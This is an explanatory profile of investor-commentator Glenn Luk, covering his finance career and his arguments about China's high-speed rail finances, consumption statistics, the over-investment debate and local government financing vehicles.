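# Glenn Luk: investor and commentator on China's economy and technology

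## Career in finance and the move to public writing

Glenn Luk is an American investor who writes about China's economy, industry and technology. He began as an investment banker in Hong Kong, spent close to a decade in New York in private equity (buying control of companies, improving them and selling them), and in 2014 helped start an online health-insurance business. He publishes his commentary on X (as @GlennLuk), in the newsletter *reading, writing & investing*, and on podcasts. In much of it, he disputes the widespread belief that China builds too much, that its people spend too little, and that this kind of growth cannot last.

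The commentary's appeal comes mostly from Luk's unusual mix of skills. Steve Hsu, a Michigan State University physicist and founder of several technology companies, came across Luk on X and invited him onto the podcast *Manifold*. Hsu said he pays attention when someone with real business experience and a cultural background in the region talks about China. Luk's own explanation was that the financial accounts that would settle many arguments are in Chinese, and few people with a casual interest in trains will translate a railway's balance sheet.

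Manifold's *Glenn Luk* (2024), a ninety-minute conversation that Hsu released on 18 April, is the fullest account of Luk's career, as told by Luk himself. Outside records match his account of his years in banking and private equity fairly closely, but they confirm little of what he says about the years after 2014.

### Hong Kong, New York and a startup

Luk studied at the University of Pennsylvania. The financial-data site Zonebourse lists a bachelor's degree in computer science engineering, finance and information systems from the university's Wharton School, which matches what Luk told Hsu. He had planned to work in Silicon Valley and interned at a technology company in the summer of 2000, but then the dot-com bubble burst. That winter he chose Deutsche Bank in Asia over a small American bank specialising in technology, at a time when few of his classmates were considering Asia.

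He stayed in Hong Kong for about three years from 2001, working on mergers and acquisitions, mostly for state-owned oil, gas and power companies in China, Japan and South Korea. Chinese state companies were only starting to buy businesses abroad, and the bankers guided them through the unfamiliar customs of these deals. Through his work on power deals, Luk saw a country short of almost everything. China could not build generating plants fast enough to meet demand, and imported equipment was expensive for an economy at its level of development. Officials were keen on Western-style reform. They had already sold stakes in power producers such as Huaneng and Datang and were experimenting with breaking up the grid. Luk recalled that some of this enthusiasm cooled after the American energy trader Enron collapsed. He was describing events from two decades earlier, when he was a junior banker, and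 he told Hsu that he had little direct contact with the chairmen and chief executives involved.

Luk left because he was bored with oil and gas and because the kind of banker who could win business was changing. The Hong Kong team wrote its pitches in English and sent them to Beijing, where graduates of China's best universities worked as what Luk called "glorified translators". The team then presented to mainland executives through an interpreter. This could not last in a business that depends on relationships, and the bank hired a mainland-born director who had trained at Rothschild in London. Luk, who had grown up in the United States, concluded that he would struggle to rise in a business that increasingly favoured people with that background.

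Luk says he moved back to New York in 2004 and then found a job at Investcorp, a private equity firm based in Bahrain. Zonebourse lists him as leaving Deutsche Bank in December 2004 and joining Investcorp in April 2005. *Investcorp loses tech investors* (Primack, 2013), a short report for *Fortune*, also gives 2005 as the year he joined. The dates are consistent if he moved some months before starting the job.

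At Investcorp he joined the technology group, which ran its own funds inside the larger firm. The group began with late-stage venture capital, buying minority stakes in young companies that already had sales, and shifted towards buying controlling stakes. According to Primack, it bought small and mid-sized technology companies and had closed its latest fund in early 2008 with $500 million. Primack credits Luk with deals including the telecom equipment maker Kentrox, the anti-counterfeiting company OpSec Security, T3Media and Wireless Telecom Group. According to Zonebourse, he also held board seats at OpSec and the marketing company Zeta Interactive. Luk lists semiconductors, telecom equipment, business software, digital marketing and security among the industries he covered. He first heard American executives worry about Huawei around 2005, while working in telecom.

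The exact date Luk left Investcorp is unclear. In December 2013 Primack reported that he appeared to have left, since he was no longer on the firm's website. Investcorp declined to comment. Zonebourse lists him there until June 2014. Luk said only that he moved on in 2014, after the group had finished investing its third fund.

Luk says he next started a company with friends who were internet entrepreneurs. It was built around the web address healthcare.com and helped Americans compare and buy health insurance. The venture followed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that set up public marketplaces for individual policies. Luk and his partners were betting that insurance, which most working Americans get through an employer, would gradually become something people chose for themselves. HealthCareInsider's *Howard Yeh* describes Yeh as a co-founder who helped make the company one of the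 country's leading online health-insurance marketplaces, and a copy of his professional profile at Icebreaker Labs lists him as chief executive from October 2014. Yeh graduated from Wharton in 2000, which is consistent with Luk's account but does not confirm it, and Luk is the only source for his own part in the founding. He did not stay long. He credits his partners with the company's growth, and spent part of 2014 and 2015 on a sabbatical in Taiwan.

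He told Hsu that he had since invested in blockchain, education technology and internet companies and worked directly on some of them. He named none, so nobody can check this or judge how the investments turned out. His visible work since the interview has been commentary, with no new company position.

### Having to be right

Luk distinguishes sharply between the banking and investing halves of his finance career. Bankers collect a fee for their advice, but investors lose money if their judgement is bad, so, in his words, "you have to be right". Private equity taught him due diligence, in which a buyer reads the accounts, talks to managers and checks the seller's claims against the figures before signing a deal.

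Around the same time, Luk began buying shares for himself and discovered Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger, who ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. He calls himself more of a Munger man. Munger urged investors to build a "latticework of mental models", meaning a set of basic ideas from many fields that they could apply to problems in other fields. Luk's newsletter uses the term "mental models" in its tagline, which the directory Reletter gives as "Mental models for business, investing and economic development".

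One model from the interview applies to both Asian food markets and railways. Luk observed that many of these markets make little money from food and instead earn rent from stallholders, who pay for access to the crowd. Railway stations also draw crowds, so judging a railway by ticket sales alone leaves out part of the business. Another model came from a university demography class, where he learned to think in cohorts, groups of people born around the same time whose shared experiences stay with them through life. He estimates that about 85% of China's elderly were once farmers, and he thinks this explains more about how they spend than any general theory of the Chinese consumer.

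When Luk applies the method to a whole country, he works from the top down. He forms a broad view, then tests it on one region, industry or company, where the numbers refer to things a person could go and count. He complains that too many economists stop at the broad view, and argues that China is too big and varied to be understood through a few national ratios. He is similarly cautious about his own impressions. The people he talks to in China belong mostly to the richest 5 to 10%, and he has to remind himself that their gloom does not represent the mood of the whole country.

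It also shapes how he reads Chinese official statistics, which many foreigners dismiss as invented. Luk began with the same suspicion. After comparing detailed figures for one industry with company accounts, he came to see the statisticians as "bean counters" who merge dozens of imperfect series, sometimes count the wrong things and often revise. He accepts that politics affects the headline growth rate because everybody watches it. Officials may smooth it by timing stimulus or by adjusting the GDP deflator, the measure of inflation used to convert growth in money terms into growth in real output. But he sees no wholesale fabrication in the underlying data. That conclusion is reasonable for the well-documented industry he studied but weaker for others, where outsiders have fewer company accounts to compare.

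The investor's rule also applies only partly to commentary. When a fund misjudges a company, its backers can see the loss, but a writer who misjudges an economy loses some standing at most, and perhaps none if readers already agree.

### From a small blog to podcasts

Luk began writing in response to what he was reading. In Hong Kong in the early 2000s, he had a Bloomberg terminal full of articles, and some books carried predictions that bad bank loans would bring China down, but he did not see this happening around him. He kept a small personal blog, and one of its first serious posts followed a ride on Taiwan's new high-speed railway in 2007. He calculated that the United States could have built its own high-speed network for the cost of the war on terror, at Taiwan's prices per kilometre. His later work also covers trains and uses unit costs to make comparisons missing from the news.

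On X, Luk joins ongoing debates, such as whether the Chinese economy is already larger than the American one after adjusting for price differences between the two countries. He makes longer arguments in his free Substack newsletter, which was running by April 2024, when Hsu linked to its essay on the finances of high-speed rail in the notes to the *Manifold* episode. Reletter classes the newsletter as a weekly, and the issues it lists belong to long series, one on the companies through which Chinese local governments borrow and another on consumption and investment.

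Luk has also made his arguments on podcasts. After *Manifold*, his main venue has been *China Tech Talk*, whose host, TP Huang, covers new energy, AI, semiconductors, robotics and military technology. The newsletter aiproem describes Huang as an independent analyst with a large following on X and Substack. Luk first appeared on the show on 17 July 2025, in an 83-minute episode on high-speed rail (Huang, 2025). He returned on 6 February 2026 for a longer conversation, *Discussion with Glenn Luk on China's investment priorities over past 30 years* (Huang, 2026), about how Chinese investment moved from export factories to property and infrastructure, and then to high technology.

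Both hosts are friendly to Luk. Hsu opened by describing the present as an era of "propagandized narrative" about East Asia, and Huang thanks Luk in the notes for helping to debunk myths about the railways. Neither show included a critic, so the interviews show Luk's views well but do little to test them.

### GDP and the quarrel over Chinese investment

Most of Luk's opponents start from national accounts, so the terms matter. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Statisticians can measure it by adding up what buyers spend on that output:

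GDP = C + I + G + NX

C is consumption, what households spend on food, rent, phones or haircuts. I is investment, which here means spending on things that will be useful for years, such as factories, machines, railways and new housing, not buying shares. G is government spending on services like schools and defence. NX is net exports, or exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because the first three items include goods made abroad. Net exports are usually a small part of the total, but they can contribute a good deal to its growth. Analysts on the podcast of Trivium China, a research firm, attributed about a third of China's growth in 2025 to the trade surplus, the highest contribution in roughly three decades.

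The equation is true by definition, so the shares must add up to 100%, but it cannot show what causes what. China's shares are unusual. Household consumption is officially about 40% of GDP. According to GlobalCapital's *CHINA ECONOMY*, investment rose from 35% in 2000 to 48% in 2012, a level that only the Democratic Republic of Congo and São Tomé exceeded.

Michael Pettis, an economist at the Carnegie Endowment's China centre, has argued for many years that this cannot go on. In *There's a Cost to Mainland Overinvestment* (Pettis, 2009), he warned that the building boom after the financial crisis might help for a while, but that if it held back household incomes it would also hold back the consumption China needed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a new statement of the argument in April. On this account, Beijing sets high growth targets but cannot make households spend faster, so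 it relies on investment, the part of GDP it controls, whether or not anyone needs what gets built.

Suppose a country wants to raise consumption from 40% to 50% of GDP in ten years. If GDP grows by 4% a year, consumption has to grow by about 6.3% a year and everything else by only 2.1%. If consumption grows by only 4%, the same shift reduces GDP growth to about 1.7%. Pettis works through this problem in his Carnegie Endowment simulations, and he doubts that steering investment into technology would solve it.

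The other side began by disputing the figures. Yukon Huang (2011), in *Misinterpreting China's Economy*, argued that flawed statistics understate consumption and overstate investment, though he did not expect the consumption share to rise much until Beijing spent more on welfare or sold state assets. Pettis replied through the Carnegie Endowment (2013) that even the largest corrections leave consumption extraordinarily low, and that some spending officially counted as consumption, such as that on household appliances, looks more like investment. The dispute has since moved to how much people consume rather than how much they spend. Pekingnology's *China's Consumption Is Not Nearly as Low as It Appears* presents a brief in which the Chinese think tank CF40 finds a much narrower gap with rich countries on this measure.

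Better measurement would still not explain why consumption is low. The economist Xu Gao accepts that Chinese households consume too little but reverses the usual explanation. He argues that the state and companies keep too much of the national income, and that investment has to absorb savings that would otherwise sit idle. In his view, cutting investment before households get a larger share would deepen the slump. Xu and Pettis both want more income to reach households, but they disagree about what should happen to investment in the meantime.

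Luk opposes what he calls the "Over-Investment Thesis", the view that China invests too much and consumes too little, so its growth model must reverse. He once found at least part of it persuasive. When China began laying high-speed track in the 2000s, he assumed, like most people he read, that a state spending hundreds of billions of dollars in a hurry was bound to waste much of it. After the railway published its accounts, he went through them.

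## High-speed rail: the argument from company accounts

China Railway, the state-owned company that runs the national passenger and freight network, began publishing accounts in 2013. The government had just turned the railway ministry into a company after corruption allegations and a fatal high-speed crash near Wenzhou in 2011. The company raised much of its money by selling bonds, and bond buyers need to see accounts. Luk discovered the accounts only several years later.

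Luk told Hsu that he had expected waste and had also doubted that China was developing fast enough to build a high-speed rail network. He first rode a mainland high-speed train in 2016. He already accepted the social case for trains in a country without room for every family to own a car, but he had no way to think about the numbers. Critics held that the trains ran through places where few people lived, and that officials borrowed to build them mainly because construction raises GDP. Luk checked these beliefs against the company's accounts and operating data.

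### How Luk thinks the railway pays its way

A railway spends most of its money before the first train runs and very little on each extra passenger, so an empty line is ruinous. Luk found that the lines were busier than their reputation suggested, even in the early years. Use fell to its lowest point around 2015 and 2016, when a second wave of lines had just opened, and then rose until 2019. The pandemic cut ridership sharply and pushed the company into losses. The recovery convinced Luk that the demand was real. By April 2024, he said, ridership was back to 92 or 93% of what it would have been had the earlier growth continued.

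Luk did not explain how he projected the earlier growth, or whether he was counting trips or distance travelled, so nobody can reproduce that percentage. Passenger numbers have kept rising. Zhu (2026), in *国铁集团上半年净利润18.5亿元，多项运输指标创新高*, reports 2.348 billion trips on China's railways in the first half of 2026, a record for the period and 5% more than a year earlier. But that total includes slower trains, and passenger numbers can reach a record while still being below their earlier trend.

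Tickets are only part of China Railway's income. Like MTR, which runs Hong Kong's metro, it rents space to shops and restaurants. It also sells food on trains and carries advertising. Luk said that a famous Chinese economist who criticised the network had left this business out of his analysis.

The company's figures support Luk's point that non-transport income is important. Xinhua's *China Railway's transport revenue tops 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2026) gives transport revenue of 1,020 billion yuan for 2025, up 3.1%, which implies about 990 billion for 2024. Total revenue in 2024 was 1,283 billion yuan, according to a bond prospectus summary in the China Securities Journal (2026), so other business brought in roughly 293 billion, or 23% of the total. Transport costs, including interest and depreciation, came to 1,053 billion, so the company would have lost money on transport alone. But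 the summary does not break down the other business, some of which may have little to do with station crowds.

Luk says the company sets fares high enough to repay its debts at 3 to 4% interest but does not try to earn a return on equity, the money its owners have put in. The accounts fit this description closely. A later prospectus summary in the China Securities Journal (2026) lists 1,538.5 billion yuan of railway construction bonds outstanding in September 2026, with annual interest of 53.7 billion, or about 3.5%. In 2024 the whole company made a net profit of 3.9 billion yuan on equity of 3,563 billion, a return of about 0.1%.

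Luk says the missing return goes to other people. Travellers receive part of it as cheap fares. A ticket from Beijing to Tianjin cost 58 yuan when the line opened, and Luk said some fares were still below that, although household incomes had risen three- or fourfold since 2009. There are also externalities, which are effects on people other than the buyer and seller. For example, people who never take the train gain from cleaner air and emptier roads. Luk argues that private owners would raise fares to suit themselves and ignore these gains.

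The argument is sound in principle, but Luk did not put a value on the benefits in the interview. If the owners could have earned 3.5% on their equity elsewhere, they are giving up roughly 120 billion yuan a year. The cheap fares and externalities would have to be worth at least that much for the public to come out ahead.

Luk also drew confidence from the involvement of the World Bank, which he said had financed four of the early lines between 2008 and 2014 and could inspect the projects in detail. The World Bank's *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (2019) covers debt service, break-even fares, and how the economic return changes with the number of passengers. Luk cited it for a maintenance cost of "something like" 1.8 to 2.3 million yuan per kilometre a year, or 18 to 23 billion yuan for every 10,000 kilometres. The company has to cover this running cost before it pays any interest.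 The World Bank's involvement makes invented figures less likely, though a lender also has some interest in presenting its projects as successes.

### Can the railway pay its debts?

Luk told Hsu that China Railway had about 200 billion in revenue and 70 billion in EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), a rough measure of the cash available to service debt. He did not name a currency, but he must have meant dollars, because 200 billion yuan would be less than a sixth of the company's revenue. In the 2024 accounts, converted at about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, revenue was $178 billion and EBITDA was $56 billion. Luk's revenue figure was about 12% too high and his EBITDA figure about 25% too high, which does not change the argument much.

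The latest full year with a breakdown of costs in the two prospectus summaries is 2024. Adding finance costs (mostly interest) and depreciation back to pre-tax profit gives EBITDA, in billions of yuan:

35.0 + 163.9 + 207.4 ≈ 406

The summary does not list amortisation separately, so the true figure may be a little higher.

| China Railway in 2024 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| EBITDA | 406 |
| Finance costs | 164 |
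| Income tax | 31 |
| EBITDA left after both | 211 |
| Debt repaid during the year | 768 |
| New borrowing during the year | 782 |

EBITDA was about two and a half times finance costs, so the company could comfortably pay its interest, but its earnings were too small to repay the debt falling due. It repaid 768 billion yuan and borrowed 782 billion, mostly replacing old loans with new ones.

This is normal for a business whose bridges and tunnels last for generations, and China Railway borrows on very good terms. It paid 6% on a twenty-year bond in 2011 and 2.28% on a thirty-year bond in August 2026. Cheaper borrowing also explains the latest improvement in interest cover, which rose to 2.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. EBITDA was about 3% lower than a year earlier, but finance costs fell by 9%.

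Interest rates could rise again. China Railway had about 5.1 trillion yuan of loans and bonds at the end of 2024. An extra percentage point of interest on all of it would cost 51 billion yuan a year, more than the company's pre-tax profit for 2024. Luk pointed to the investors who rely on these bonds for income as a reason to take the accounts seriously. The company has paid all its bonds on time, according to the September prospectus. But investors lend to a state-owned railway partly because they expect the state to stand behind it, so their confidence is weak evidence that the lines are good investments.

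If China Railway stopped building and put the remaining 211 billion yuan towards its debt every year, it would take about 24 years to pay the debt off, or somewhat less as interest payments fell. This assumes that it replaces no trains, track or buildings as they wear out. Depreciation, the accountants' estimate of a year's wear on these assets, was 207 billion yuan, and subtracting it leaves only the net profit of about 4 billion. The company can postpone some replacement, but not all of it for two decades. The accounts therefore support Luk's claim that the railway can carry its debt, but give much less reason to expect that it will pay the debt off.

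They also cover far more than high-speed trains. China Railway carried 2.015 billion tonnes of freight in the first half of 2026 and runs many ordinary passenger services, and the summaries do not separate the profits of each. The tax bill suggests that results vary widely within the group. China's standard corporate tax rate is 25%, yet the company paid 31 billion yuan on a pre-tax profit of 35 billion. Most likely, its profitable subsidiaries paid tax in full and the losses of others did not reduce the group's bill. Even if the group as a whole can pay its interest, many of its lines may not earn enough to cover their own.

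### The "gray rhino" and the overbuilding charge

Zhao Jian, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, made the best-known case against the network in January 2019. He called it a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that people ignore. In the interview, Luk did not name the economist he was answering, but he uses Zhao's phrase in his newsletter essay on the railway.

Zhao's main evidence was traffic density, the number of passengers who travel over an average kilometre of line in a year. Zhao (2019) calculated in *What's Not Great About China's High-Speed Rail?* that the Chinese average in 2015 was 17 million, half of Japan's 34 million. Beijing–Shanghai, the busiest line, reached 48 million, while Lanzhou–Urumqi, across the thinly populated north-west, had only 2.3 million. Zhao thought a network this large and lightly used could burden the railway company and local governments with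 debts they would struggle to repay.

Luk's account of ridership is a good partial answer. Zhao's figures come from the years when, according to Luk, the network was used least, and traffic grew afterwards. But average traffic would have had to double to reach the Japanese level, and Lanzhou–Urumqi would have needed more than seven times its traffic just to reach the Chinese average. Growth in total traffic does not show that the weakest lines have filled up. Income from shops does not make up for low traffic on those lines, because empty stations attract few tenants.

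More than seven years later, China Railway has not suffered the crisis Zhao feared, and it made a net profit of 13 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *前三季度国铁集团实现营业总收入9143亿元* (2026). Both facts support Luk's argument. Zhao's concern about local governments is harder to assess from these accounts, because if a local government borrowed to buy its share of a new line, the debt would be on its own books or those of a company it controls. China Railway's balance sheet would show only the capital it received.

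Zhao also objected that China had spent money on high-speed lines that it could have spent on ordinary railways, according to CGTN's *Experts warn of 'grey rhino' risks in high-speed railways*. This is an argument about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. Company accounts cannot settle it, because they record what China Railway earned on the network it built but not what the country would have gained from using the same money for freight lines, schools or tax cuts. Whether the railway makes or loses money therefore does not show whether it was a good use of the country's savings.

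Luk's method of testing a broad claim against one sector's accounts has limits. The accounts are good evidence against the belief that high-speed rail is about to bankrupt its owner. But the over-investment thesis is mainly about what China gives up by building so much, so the railway company's solvency does not refute it. Hsu raised a similar difficulty during the interview, saying he still could not decide whether America's enormous spending on freeways after the Second World War had been good for the country overall.

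The argument returned in 2025, when Lu Dadao, an economic geographer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, attacked the whole programme. Pekingnology's *China massively overbuilt high-speed rail, says leading economic geographer* translates his essay, in which he argues that the network is too large and too little used, that its builders ignored basic economics, and that it has weakened public finances and disrupted regional planning.

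Lu's critics defended the network in different ways. JRUrbaneNetwork (2025) asks, in the full title of the rebuttal *Is China's High Speed Railway System Massively Overbuilt*, whether the system is massively overbuilt, just overbuilt, or will be overbuilt in future. The distinction matters because engineers cannot easily add tracks a few at a time as demand grows, so a well-planned line may have spare room for years. Wong, in *China's High-Speed Rail*, concedes that China has overbuilt and that some trains run empty, but explains that planners expect the investment to pay off later. Dylan Brady of the National University of Singapore, in an article by Wain-Williams, compares the railways to highways and power grids and says that not every line has to make a direct profit.

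Brady's reply is the closest to Luk's, and it is partly persuasive, since few people expect a country road to earn a profit. But it cannot justify every route, because the same defence would apply equally to a line that almost nobody uses. Judging a particular line requires comparing its costs with its benefits, including the time its passengers save. The World Bank used this kind of analysis and had to test how far its results depended on passenger numbers, which are also the basis of Zhao and Lu's criticism.

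### Existing lines and new ones

Luk called the existing network "largely self sufficient" but told Hsu that the company still has to take on debt to build new lines. The 2024 cash figures broadly support the first claim. Operations brought in 394 billion yuan, and the company paid 128 billion in interest and dividends, leaving 266 billion. That exceeded the year's depreciation, so the company probably had enough to keep its existing lines and trains in good order.

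China Railway did not have enough cash to expand as well. Its capital spending on old and new assets was 434 billion yuan, 168 billion more than the cash available. Borrowing covered little of the difference, since new loans exceeded repayments by only 14 billion. Investors in the company and its subsidiaries put in 177 billion of new capital. The state owns China Railway, so much of this was presumably public money. In that year, expansion depended more on new capital than on the extra debt Luk described.

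The new capital also helps to explain why the company's finances appear to be improving. Liabilities fell from 63.5% of assets at the end of 2024 to 61.49% in September 2026. The ratio fell because assets grew, while liabilities barely changed, going from 6,200 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to 6,252 billion in June 2026.

Zhu reports that China Railway planned to spend 520 billion yuan on infrastructure in 2026 and open more than 2,000 kilometres of line, while promising to build ahead of need but not excessively. Its priorities include routes into Xinjiang and Tibet and along the borders. Some of these lines may have strategic or social value, but they are more likely to resemble Lanzhou–Urumqi than Beijing–Shanghai. The profits of the busy eastern routes are a poor guide to how many people will use them.

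## Consumption, property and debt: the argument from national statistics

In a series of newsletter essays, Luk examines the thesis that China over-invests. As Reletter lists them, the essays start from the common view that China "consumes too little and saves too much", and the related view that it "invests too much". Luk calls the two views a dyad, or matched pair, because both come from the GDP equation. If households spend a small share of GDP, the rest must go to investment, government services or net exports. He treats low consumption as the foundation of the over-investment thesis.

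The thesis starts from the assumption that the consumption figure is roughly right. Official statistics probably understate Chinese household consumption, but the official corrections so far are much too small to make China look like an ordinary economy. Even a large correction would not reduce the country's debts.

### Statisticians who miscount

Luk told Hsu that the global standards for GDP leave countries a lot of room for interpretation, and that older versions missed some economic activity, especially in services. He also pointed to China's communist past, which did affect how it measured its economy. Statisticians usually calculate GDP by adding up spending, output or incomes, and the three results should agree. An article quoted in hsu.cy's *Note (2025-11-21 19:43)* (2025) explains that until 1993 China used a fourth method, from the Soviet Union, that counted mainly physical goods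 and left out many services.

Luk was less reliable on the current rules. In April 2024, he seemed to say that the older standard China had been using was the 2008 edition of the UN's System of National Accounts. The older edition dates from 1993, and the 2008 edition was the newest until the UN adopted a successor in 2025. Luk may have misspoken, since he was right that China adopted the newer rules slowly. But newer rules do not always raise the consumption share. The 2008 edition counts research and development as investment, and China's investment figure rose when it adopted that rule in 2016.

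In a 2014 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Yukon Huang recalled that the head of the statistics bureau's national accounts department had acknowledged in 2009 that the household consumption figures were deficient. They relied on an outdated sample survey, missed some cash purchases and free social services, and did not value owner-occupied homes at market prices. This fits Luk's portrayal of the statisticians as bean counters.

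Some outside estimates of the missing consumption were very large. Huang cited a 2008 Morgan Stanley study that put GDP about 30%, and consumption per person as much as 80%, above the official figures. *China's Missing Consumption* (Gatley, 2013) gives the official household share of GDP as 35%. Morgan Stanley's numbers would raise that share to up to about 48% (35 × 1.8 ÷ 1.3), slightly below the 50 to 60% that Gatley describes as more common among major countries.

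Growth rates are a separate problem. Luk accepts that officials may smooth the headline rate, for instance through the GDP deflator. If GDP grows by 4% in money terms and the deflator shows prices falling by 1%, reported real growth is about 5%. If prices were actually flat, real growth was only 4%. Rhodium Group's *No Quick Fixes* similarly argues that official figures probably overstated consumption growth, because other data point to a fall in household spending in 2022 and only a modest recovery in 2023 and early 2024.

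Both complaints can be true, because statisticians can miss much of household consumption and still overstate its growth. Any one year's growth figure may be wrong even if nobody is inventing the data wholesale.

### A worked example: rent that nobody pays

Homeowners pay no rent but still have the use of a home, so national accounts include imputed rent, an estimate of what owners would pay as tenants, in household consumption. China used to base this estimate on the cost of the housing. In December 2024 its statisticians switched to market rents and added new information from an economic census.

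The new rent method added 1.34 trillion yuan to China's 2023 GDP and the census added another 2.03 trillion, according to *China's Housing-Service Revision* (Nomura, 2026). The table uses an index in which the old GDP equals 100.

| China in 2023 (old GDP = 100) | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 102.7 |
| Household consumption | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| Investment | 42.1 | 42.3 |
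| Household consumption share | 39.1% | 39.6% |
| Investment share | 42.1% | 41.1% |

Household consumption rose by 3.8%, but GDP rose as well, so its share of GDP went up by only half a percentage point. The rent change alone would have taken the share to about 39.7%, but the census additions went mostly to other kinds of spending and pulled it back slightly. The rent change gave the same homes a higher value in the accounts without improving anyone's housing.

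Further revisions could also raise China's household consumption share. Nomura notes that the official change was modest compared with the housing adjustments that a productivity database for Asia had already made. Caixin Global's *The Consumption Conundrum Dividing China's Economists* (2025) puts the share at 52% in the European Union and 68% in the United States. To reach 52% through revisions alone, however, China's statisticians would have to find about 33 trillion yuan of uncounted consumption, 25 times what the new rent method added.

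Services the state provides free or cheaply could move the share further. Statisticians normally count government spending on a clinic or school as government consumption, although households benefit. They can reassign it to households as "social transfers in kind". *How economists have underestimated Chinese consumption* gives the example of community canteens, often in state-owned buildings, that sell heavily discounted meals. China has not reported such transfers cleanly in the past.

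If these services were worth 10% of GDP, counting them as household consumption would raise the household share from 39.6% to 49.6%, lower the government share by the same amount, and leave the investment share at 41.1%. Other countries' household shares would rise too, since their governments also run schools and clinics. Household and government consumption together came to only 56.6% of China's GDP in 2024, according to Caixin Global. In-kind services are therefore a good answer to the claim that Chinese households get very little, but they don't address the claim that China invests too much.

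### Low spending and low prices

In the CF40 brief, Yu and Guo compared how much food, goods, housing and services people actually consume, and found a narrower gap between China and rich countries. They still accept that China's consumption rate is low compared with economies at a similar stage of development.

Prices explain much of the difference between the two measures. If two people each get ten haircuts a year, one paying 30 yuan per haircut and the other the equivalent of 200, they consume the same amount but spend very different sums. The economist Zhang Jun, writing on interest.co.nz, notes that services in China are cheap even relative to other Chinese prices. Services make up a large part of what households buy and a smaller part of what goes into a factory or a bridge, so low service prices reduce consumption's share of spending.

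Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the Sinica podcast on China, makes a similar case in his Sinica essay *The Wasting Disease*, which does not mention Luk. He cites a cosmetics executive who thought Chinese women were buying more makeup for less money as local brands improved, and a reporter who observed that good public transport reduces the need to buy a car. He also quotes Arthur Kroeber, head of research at the consultancy Gavekal Dragonomics, who says that rebalancing towards consumption has mostly been a project of economists outside China and never one of the Chinese government.

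The transport example is a good one, and close to Luk's argument about railways. A family that takes the metro may live as well as one with a car while adding less to GDP. But makeup could also be cheap because demand is weak and companies have to cut prices to sell it. The dispute is also about more than living standards. The amount households spend still matters even when each yuan buys a lot, because lenders need repayment in money and factories need paying customers. TMGM's *China*, a summary of a Standard Chartered report, says the bank's economists think China's household consumption is probably underestimated but still consider boosting domestic demand essential.

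### Why the debt remains

In 2013, replying to earlier critics, Pettis made the most damaging objection to the argument that China's statistics count some consumption as investment. If a city borrows 100 yuan and statisticians later decide that 20 of it paid for consumption, the city still owes 100 yuan but has only 80 yuan of investment. Pettis wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that nobody would argue that debt-funded consumption is more sustainable than debt-funded investment. He and Luk do not appear to have debated the objection directly.

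This is a convincing answer to relabelling, but less so when statisticians find activity they had missed, because the economy behind the debt is then larger. A debt ratio of 300% of GDP would have fallen to about 292% after the 2023 revision. That improvement is partly illusory, since imputed rent gives a homeowner no cash to pay a bank or taxes. Unrecorded wages and business income would help more if the government could tax them.

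Pettis (2026), in *Is China's High-Quality Investment Output Economically Viable?*, also addresses Luk's favourite kind of evidence. He argues that first-rate infrastructure and rapid technological progress do not refute the over-investment thesis, because earlier countries that overinvested often had both. A country can build excellent railways and still pay more for them than they add to its income. He blames China's low consumption share on hidden transfers from households to investors. For example, if banks pay savers very little interest, they can lend cheaply to builders, and the savers have less to spend. Pettis (2024), in *China Needs a Very High Consumption Share of GDP Growth*, expects reversing this to take Beijing many years of determined effort.

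Chinese economists share much of this diagnosis. Wang Xiaolu argues in *Why More Stimulus Has Meant Weaker Demand in China* that years of loose money and state investment have weakened consumption and deepened overcapacity. He wants a more neutral monetary policy and more public spending on people's livelihoods. Wang is well known for surveys that found large unreported incomes among wealthy Chinese households, so it is hard to dismiss him as someone who takes official figures at face value.

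Xu writes in *Why curbing investment can backfire in China* that simply building less also risks deflation. Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, has pointed out that China still has relatively little capital. A reader of Roach's newsletter replied that this did not weaken the case for boosting domestic demand, which Roach himself often makes. The reader was right that the two points are compatible, since a country may need many more machines and hospitals and still waste money on the particular things it builds.

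Beijing's plans for 2026 are closer to Xu's advice than to Wang's. In *Three Questions China Must Clarify to Promote Effective Investment*, Xu discusses an agenda that includes more investment from the central budget, ultra-long treasury bonds for major projects and larger bond quotas for local governments. Whether this adds to the problem depends on what the projects earn or save, which the national investment share does not measure. The best place to look is the local companies that built much of the country's infrastructure.

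### Local government financing vehicles

A local government financing vehicle, or LGFV, is a company that a Chinese local government owns and uses to borrow. For many years the law barred most local governments from borrowing directly, so they set up these companies, gave them land or other assets, and had them borrow from banks and bond investors to build roads, sewers and industrial parks. Many of these projects earn little, so repayment often depends on the local government, which got much of its money from selling land to property developers.

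Luk has written a newsletter series on local government financing vehicles (LGFVs), which suit his method less well than China Railway does. In *The Rise and Fall of LGFVs*, Sine counts nearly 12,000 of them, of which only 3,000 publish accounts that an investor can read. The other three-quarters may be in worse condition, and an investor can infer little about an LGFV in a poor inland county from a sound one in a rich coastal city.

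Caixin Global's *The Unfinished Transformation of China's LGFVs* (2025) reports that China's finance ministry put the hidden debt of local government financing vehicles (LGFVs) at 14.3 trillion yuan in late 2023, about 11% of that year's GDP. This is debt that local governments are legally responsible for but keep off their books. LGFVs also have debts of their own. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The ABCs of LGFVs* (2024) explains that investors believe local governments back all LGFV debt, so LGFVs borrow too cheaply and attract more money than their projects justify.

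The bond market supports that explanation. In *The Government-Led Credit Cycle in China's LGFV Bonds and the Real Effects*, Geng, Liu and Pan (2025) found that the difference in borrowing costs between LGFVs in risky and safer cities depended mainly on investors' expectations of a central government bailout, and much less on the state of the local economy. The difference narrowed sharply when Beijing introduced a "Debt Resolution" policy in 2023. Calm in this market is therefore better evidence of Beijing's intentions than of the value of the roads and industrial parks.

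LGFVs also show signs of strain. García Herrero, in *China's LGFVs could be a new and bigger grey rhino*, calculates that the share of issuers that had defaulted on commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, rose from 2.34% in January 2023 to 4.63% in August 2024. The number of LGFVs with overdue repayments rose from 7 to at least 53. That is a small fraction of the 12,000 LGFVs, and García Herrero agrees that the sector as a whole remained stable.

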